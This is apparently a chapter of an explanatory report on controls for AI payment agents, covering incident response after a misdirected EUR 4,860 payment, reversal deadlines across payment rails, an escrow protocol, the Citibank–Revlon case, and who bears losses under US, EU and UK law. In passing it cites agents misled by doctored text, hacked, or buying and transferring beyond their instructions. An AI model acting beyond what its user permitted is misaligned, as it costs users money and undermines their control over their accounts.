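Alder can find this error by checking a record from Birch. Many suppliers send their customers a monthly statement of account, and Birch's would still list invoice 1047 as unpaid. The statement can also show a duplicate payment, which appears as money Birch owes Alder, or an unused credit for damaged goods. Alder has to request the statement through a known contact.

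A supplier's statement doesn't help if the supplier is part of the fraud. An employee who orders work from their own company and falsely confirms its completion can make every record match. This fraud is easier to find by checking suppliers than payments. Alder could compare its suppliers' bank accounts and addresses with those of its employees, and ask someone at the firm other than the employee who ordered the work to show what the supplier produced.

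Paying in advance creates a different problem, because Alder may not notice that the goods never arrived. If it pays a EUR 3,000 deposit on 30 November for a machine due on 15 January, the payment matches the bank statement the next day and the software closes the record. Nothing then prompts anyone to ask about the machine. The intent record should therefore list the payment and the delivery as separate items, so that the match closes only the payment. The delivery stays open until someone other than the buyer confirms that the machine has arrived. If nobody has confirmed it by 15 January, the delivery becomes an exception.

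## Stopping, recovering and paying for a wrong payment

Suppose the reconciliation on the morning of 1 December shows that the EUR 4,860.00 for invoice 1047 went to account 9026, and Birch says by phone that it doesn't own the account. Alder now has a confirmed exception. It still owes Birch the money, a stranger has it, and the agent that sent it may be about to send more.

### The first hour

Alder should respond in this order:

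1. Suspend the agent's authority to execute payments.
2. Hold every payment still waiting, including retries, future-dated orders at the bank and signed stablecoin authorisations that nobody has submitted.
3. Copy the records, before anyone restarts the agent.
4. Notify the bank or other payment provider.
5. Ask for the money back.

Stopping the agent comes first because the wrong payment may be one of a series. If a firm paid out EUR 100,000 in an eight-hour day and an attacker diverted all of it, the firm would lose about EUR 208 a minute. If it spent 40 minutes on the phone to the bank trying to recover EUR 4,860 before suspending the agent, it could lose more than EUR 8,300 in that time. If two people are available, one can suspend the agent while the other calls the bank.

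The second step is separate because suspension only stops new payments. The bank will still send an order it already holds for 3 December, whatever Alder's gateway does.

The records should be copied before anyone calls the bank, because they can disappear. Lobstar Wilde, the agent that gave away its tokens, had lost its memory of them when a session crashed. At Alder, a restart could erase the text that misled the agent. The copy should include everything the agent read, its tool calls, the original email, the approval and the gateway's log. Ordinary software can make this copy in seconds, so it need not delay the call.

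The bank needs the payment's amount, time, destination and end-to-end ID, and the reason for the request. The reason matters because duplicate and fraudulent payments can have different deadlines.

The agent should not take part in the recovery. Alder still has to pay Birch, and an agent told to "fix invoice 1047" might send that payment before the gateway has cancelled a pending retry. The replacement payment needs a fresh approval and a new version of the idempotency key. Once Alder pays Birch, it will have paid EUR 9,720.00 for a debt of EUR 4,860.00 and will be EUR 4,860.00 short until it recovers the first payment.

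Some exceptions, such as an unexpected EUR 20 delivery charge, need only a question to the shop. After a wrong destination, an unexplained duplicate or a missing approval, the agent should be suspended from making payments, but it can still propose them for a clerk to execute.

### What each payment rail can reverse

The table gives the usual routes for getting money back. ACH is the US system that processes bank transfers in batches.

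| Rail | Route | Deadline | Whose consent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instant euro transfer | Recall request between the banks | 10 banking days for a duplicate or technical error; 13 months for fraud, a wrong account number or a wrong amount | Usually the recipient's |
| US wire | Cancellation request | Before the payee's bank accepts the order, if the payer wants to cancel alone | Afterwards, the payee's bank must agree, and only for certain errors |
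| US batch transfer (ACH) | Reversing entry | 5 banking days after settlement | Nobody's, but the reversal fails if the account is empty |
| Card | Dispute, known as a chargeback | Usually 120 days from the charge or the expected delivery | Nobody's at first, but the merchant can contest it |
| Stablecoin | Request to the recipient | None | The recipient's |

A recall is only a request. In a euro transfer, the recipient's bank has 15 banking days to answer and may refuse. If the payer gave a wrong account number, EU law requires both banks to help trace the money. If that fails, the payer's bank must give the payer the information it has so that the payer can bring a legal claim.

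A stablecoin's issuer may be able to freeze tokens at an address, usually in response to a legal order. Freezing stops the thief from spending the tokens but does not return them to Alder.

Card payers are in the strongest position to recover a wrong payment because the network's rules allow the money to be returned without the merchant's agreement. The outcome still depends on the grounds for the dispute. A shop that delivered exactly what the agent ordered has a good defence, even if the payer didn't want the goods.

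### What a late discovery is worth

A review that finds a wrong payment can prevent repeats and can help recover the money:

`worth of a review = repeats prevented + amount × chance of recovery on that day`

How quickly the chance of recovery falls depends on who has the money. Suppose a thief withdraws half of what is left in account 9026 every six hours. The EUR 4,860.00 would shrink to EUR 2,430.00 after six hours, about EUR 304 after a day and about EUR 19 after two days. The 13-month deadline for reporting fraud would then hardly matter, because nearly all the money would be gone by the second daily review.

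The formal deadline matters more when the recipient is honest. If Alder were a US firm and paid its rent twice by ACH, with the duplicate settling on Monday 30 November, it could reverse the duplicate until Monday 7 December. A daily review would find the duplicate in time. If Alder found it in a review at the end of December, it would have to ask the landlord for a refund or a credit against January's rent, which an honest landlord would probably give. For a card charge on the same day, the 120 days run until 30 March, so a quarterly review would be early enough but an annual audit would not.

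A payer who says a payment was unauthorised claims against its own bank, so separate deadlines apply. A US consumer should report the payment within 60 days of the bank statement. A US business loses its claim over a wire one year after the bank notifies it of the payment. In the EU and the UK, the limit is generally 13 months.

After these dates, reconciliation can still correct the books and stop a fault from recurring, but the payer can no longer use it to recover the money through the payment system. A firm that can't review its payments in time therefore needs tighter limits before payment.

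### Designs that delay finality

A delay does the least harm before the order is final. EU law lets a payer cancel a future-dated order until the end of the previous business day. If Alder orders the payment to Birch on 25 November for Monday 30 November, it can cancel until the end of Friday 27 November without anyone's consent. The wait doesn't harm Birch, which still gets its money on the due date. A waiting period for new payees works in the same way. Since October 2024, UK banks have also been able to delay a transfer by up to 72 hours if they have reasonable grounds to suspect fraud.

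Card networks separate authorisation from capture. For example, a hotel first reserves EUR 200 on the guest's card, then captures the final bill. If the hotel never captures the payment, the hold lapses. Escrow also works in two steps, but the buyer hands over actual money, which a third party or a program holds until the seller has performed.

*Agentic Settlement Protocol* (Mohammadkhani, Khekade and Kakkad, 2026) describes such an escrow for stablecoin purchases by agents. The buyer's agent signs an offer, and the money moves into a blockchain contract. An operator releases the money to the seller after the seller's system reports that it has issued the ticket, shipped the parcel or confirmed the appointment. If the seller can't deliver, the operator returns the money to the buyer. If the operator does nothing, the buyer can reclaim the money once the hold expires.

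The difficulty is that the seller's reservation and the buyer's hold run on different clocks. A seller might issue a ticket just as the buyer takes the money back. The protocol prevents this with three deadlines:

`last moment to issue + margin < escrow expiry ≤ seller's reservation expiry − clock error`

The margin covers the time the operator needs to send the release and make it final on the blockchain, plus clock error. Mohammadkhani and colleagues allow 60 seconds for sending, 120 for inclusion in a block and 30 for clock error, and expect the total margin to be under five minutes. If an airline holds a seat until 12:00:00, the escrow must expire by 11:59:30. With a five-minute margin, the airline must issue the ticket before 11:54:30. If the release still arrives too late, the buyer gets the money back and the operator has to pay the seller.

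The evidence of delivery is weaker than the timing rule. For most shipped goods and travel, software run by the operator signs a statement that the seller's system reported delivery. Mohammadkhani and colleagues acknowledge that this doesn't prove anything shipped. The buyer typically has 24 hours to challenge the statement. For invoices, the seller's own statement is enough to release the money, and the buyer has about 72 hours to challenge it. A firm that reconciles daily can use that window, but one that reconciles weekly will often miss it.

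By default, the contract also permits refunds for at least 30 days after release. The seller may have spent the money by then, so the operator can hold part of each payment in reserve, delay the rest and limit the refunds a seller could owe. The operator has to count each offer against that limit as soon as it makes the offer, just as a gateway reserves an agent's budget before paying.

Payees bear most of the cost. Suppose Birch sold EUR 100,000 of goods a month this way, with 10% of each payment held in reserve for 30 days and the rest delayed by five days. At any time, about EUR 10,000 would be in reserve and EUR 15,000 would be delayed. Borrowing EUR 25,000 at 8% to cover the gap would cost EUR 2,000 a year. The fee could cost Birch more. At the 1.5% rate in the protocol's worked example, where the fee on a $512.40 sale is $7.69, Birch would pay EUR 18,000 a year, unless the per-sale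 cap on the fee reduced it.

That may be worthwhile for selling flights to strangers' agents. It would not be for Birch, which has already delivered to a customer it knows, and Alder can get much of the benefit from a future-dated order. The three designers work for XDC AI, which would be the operator and earn the fees, and they have not yet measured a working deployment. Escrow also protects less against a wrong payee than against a late delivery, because a fraudulent seller can report a delivery that never happened.

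### Citibank and Revlon

A mistake at Citibank tested many of these controls before anyone used AI agents for payments. The bank administered a loan to the cosmetics company Revlon, collecting Revlon's payments and distributing them to the lenders. On 11 August 2020, it meant to send the lenders about $7.8 million in interest. Instead it sent nearly $894 million, almost all of it Citibank's own money, and so repaid the whole loan three years early.

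Citibank's software had no simple way to make the interest payment Revlon wanted. Staff had to enter it as a full repayment and redirect the principal to an internal account. Redirecting it required overrides in three fields, labelled "principal", "front" and "fund". A contractor filled in only the first. A second contractor checked the entry, and a Citibank manager gave the final approval. All three believed the principal would stay inside the bank. The software warned that funds would leave the bank, but it did not give the amount, and the interest was supposed to leave anyway.

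So three approvals protected little more than one would have, because everyone relied on the same misreading of the screen. Comparing the outgoing total with the intended $7.8 million would have shown that it was about 115 times too large.

Citibank found the error in a routine review the next day and began asking for the money back. Some lenders returned it. Ten investment firms, whose clients had received about $500 million, refused. They argued that Revlon owed them the money and that the amount was correct to the cent.

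In February 2021, Judge Jesse Furman of the federal district court in Manhattan agreed with the lenders. Under New York's discharge-for-value rule, a creditor who receives a mistaken payment of a genuine debt may keep it if the creditor did not cause the mistake and had no notice of it. Furman found that the lenders had reasonably believed the payment was deliberate, since a bank like Citibank was very unlikely to send almost $900 million by accident.

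The federal appeals court overturned that decision on 8 September 2022, for two reasons. The loan wasn't due until 2023, so the lenders had no right to the money yet. They also had enough warning signs to make a reasonable investor ask questions. Revlon was in serious financial trouble, its loan was trading far below face value, and nobody had announced an early repayment.

Citibank's review was almost as fast as a daily review can be, but the bank needed more than two years to establish its right to the money. The outcome depended on what the recipients were owed, which also affects whether Alder can recover a wrong payment. A thief who received the EUR 4,860.00 in account 9026 has no right to it but may have spent it. Birch would have to return a duplicate payment, because Alder owed the sum only once. But if the agent pays Birch on the due date without the manager's approval, Birch can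 probably keep the money, since the debt was real and due. A payment made a month early would be easier to recover under New York law as the appeals court read it.

### Who bears the loss under current law

When the recipient doesn't return the money, the payer, a bank, the merchant or the company that supplied the agent must bear the loss. Who bears it differs between consumers and businesses.

For US consumers' bank accounts, Regulation E generally makes the bank responsible for unauthorised transfers, beyond a limited amount that the consumer bears, unless the consumer furnished the access used to make them. Goodwin's *Authorizing Agentic Payments*, a US law firm's summary, explains that once a consumer gives an agent their credentials, its transfers are presumed authorised, even those outside its instructions. If a consumer tells an agent to spend up to $100 and it transfers $900, the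 bank owes nothing. Once the consumer tells the bank that the agent no longer has permission, later transfers are not treated as authorised, which is another reason to notify the bank quickly.

A refund claim is harder to assess when an agent has been hacked, but the consumer has a good argument for a refund if a thief stole the login from the agent's supplier. Under the official commentary to Regulation E, a transfer is unauthorised if a thief obtained the consumer's access details by fraud or robbery, and in this case the consumer never gave the thief the login.

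US businesses have less protection. Article 4A of the Uniform Commercial Code lets a bank and its customer agree on a commercially reasonable security procedure, such as a passcode. If the bank follows the procedure in good faith, the customer is generally bound by a payment order even if it didn't authorise it. The customer can avoid this by proving that the order didn't come from anyone it had entrusted with its payments, or from anyone who got access through a source it controlled. If Alder were a US firm and had given its agent the passcode, it would find that very hard to prove.

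Card disputes can shift the loss to the merchant. Under Regulation Z, which covers US consumers' credit cards, a purchase is authorised if the buyer had actual, implied or apparent authority. According to Goodwin, this arguably covers purchases by an agent that exceeded its instructions. But consumers can also dispute charges for goods that they did not accept or that did not arrive as agreed, and Goodwin expects some to dispute purchases on these grounds when they just dislike the agent's choice. Large merchants can pass the loss to the agent's supplier by contract, but small ones usually can't.

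In the EU and the UK, by contrast, a payment is authorised only if the payer consented to it, and the bank has to refund an unauthorised one by the end of the next business day unless it suspects fraud by the payer. A record that somebody used the right passcode does not necessarily prove consent. However, a payer who was grossly negligent with their credentials can lose the whole sum. The law does not directly address whether giving an agent a bank login counts as gross negligence. If the agent's supplier is a licensed payment initiation service, the bank refunds the payer first and can then claim the money from the supplier if the supplier was at fault. Larger businesses can agree to weaker protections with their banks.

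Since October 2024, UK banks have also had to reimburse up to £85,000 per claim when fraudsters trick a victim into making a bank transfer. The scheme covers consumers, very small businesses and small charities. It is based on the assumption that a person was deceived, so it is unclear whether a victim qualifies if a doctored invoice deceives only the agent.

### What banks and their critics want

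Several large US banks restricted AI agents' access to accounts in 2026. *Citi and Bank of America restrict AI agents from accessing accounts* (Albu, 2026) reported that Citi does not let outside agents log in or make transactions, although customers can give some services read-only access. Bank of America is limiting access while it works out who is liable, and wants a person to approve money leaving an account. JPMorgan Chase is blocking outside agents until it has built its own protections.

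Other customers will give agents access to their accounts anyway. CBS News' *AI agents are roaming around consumers' bank accounts* reported that many share their username and password, which breaches the bank's terms. Citi's new terms treat anything such an agent does as the customer's own act, even if the agent is hacked, according to 송 (2026), in *씨티은행, AI 에이전트가 해킹당해도 고객 책임…JP모건·PNC 이어 약관 고쳤다*. PNC and Citizens made similar changes, and Wells Fargo's were due to take effect on 24 November.

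The banks have a reasonable case that they can't judge an instruction they never saw. They also have a commercial motive, because an agent could move idle money to accounts that pay interest. Albu cites an estimate that paying 3% on such deposits would cost JPMorgan, Bank of America and Wells Fargo $47 billion a year.

Bank terms that make customers bear losses from AI agents may be unenforceable where they cover hacking. The Electronic Fund Transfer Act, which Regulation E implements, forbids agreements in which consumers waive their rights under it, so a bank cannot make customers liable for losses from a stolen login just by writing that into its terms. PYMNTS's *California Scrutinizes Bank Terms That Put AI Agent Losses on Customers* (2026) reports that California is examining whether major banks are unfairly shifting losses from AI agents to customers. PYMNTS also reported that a New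 York enforcement attorney argued at a banking conference in November that AI providers should bear the loss when their software exceeds its instructions.

Payment networks want better evidence that users permitted the payments their agents make. According to Goodwin, Visa requires companies that offer agent payments to register, authenticate the user's instruction, enforce limits that match it and keep records. A company that complies will probably avoid penalties from the network, but its customers can still sue it.

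The attorney's proposal is attractive for clear breaches because the provider, unlike the customer, can improve the agent. It is harder to apply when the instruction was incomplete. In one of Goodwin's examples, an agent books a flight that meets every stated condition but leaves one hour to clear customs and recheck bags. The customer never mentioned connection times, so the provider could say it followed the instruction. US statutes don't settle such disputes between a user and an agent's provider, so courts would have to decide them case by case, from the contract and the records.

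### What signed records settle

Fortune's *Google can track exactly how your agent spends your money* (2026) describes a user who tells an agent to find a shirt for under $30 but not to buy it. The agent buys one. The retailer has a valid order, the payment service has a valid charge, and the agent's provider has a record of the instruction not to buy. All three records are accurate, but nothing connects the charge to the task. The retailer accepted an access token that the user may have approved weeks earlier, and the provider never passed on the new restriction.

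A signed mandate for that task would settle the dispute over permission. If it allowed 15 minutes of searching and no purchases, it would not have covered the order, and the retailer could have refused the order before taking the money. For this to work, the mandate has to identify the user, the agent and the task, and the retailer and payment service have to check it. The AI AGENT Act, a bill introduced in the US Senate in July 2026, would generally require agents that act for users to keep real-time records. According to Fortune, it would not expressly require evidence linking different companies' records.

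Signatures can establish which key approved which terms and whether anyone has altered them since, but not whether the connection time was reasonable, whether a thief was using the key, or whether the goods were of acceptable quality. The law and the contracts determine who bears the loss, and a signed record can hurt the payer's case as easily as help it. If Alder's manager signed an approval for account 9026 because the screen showed only "Birch Ltd", the signature would help the bank prove that Alder had authorised the payment.
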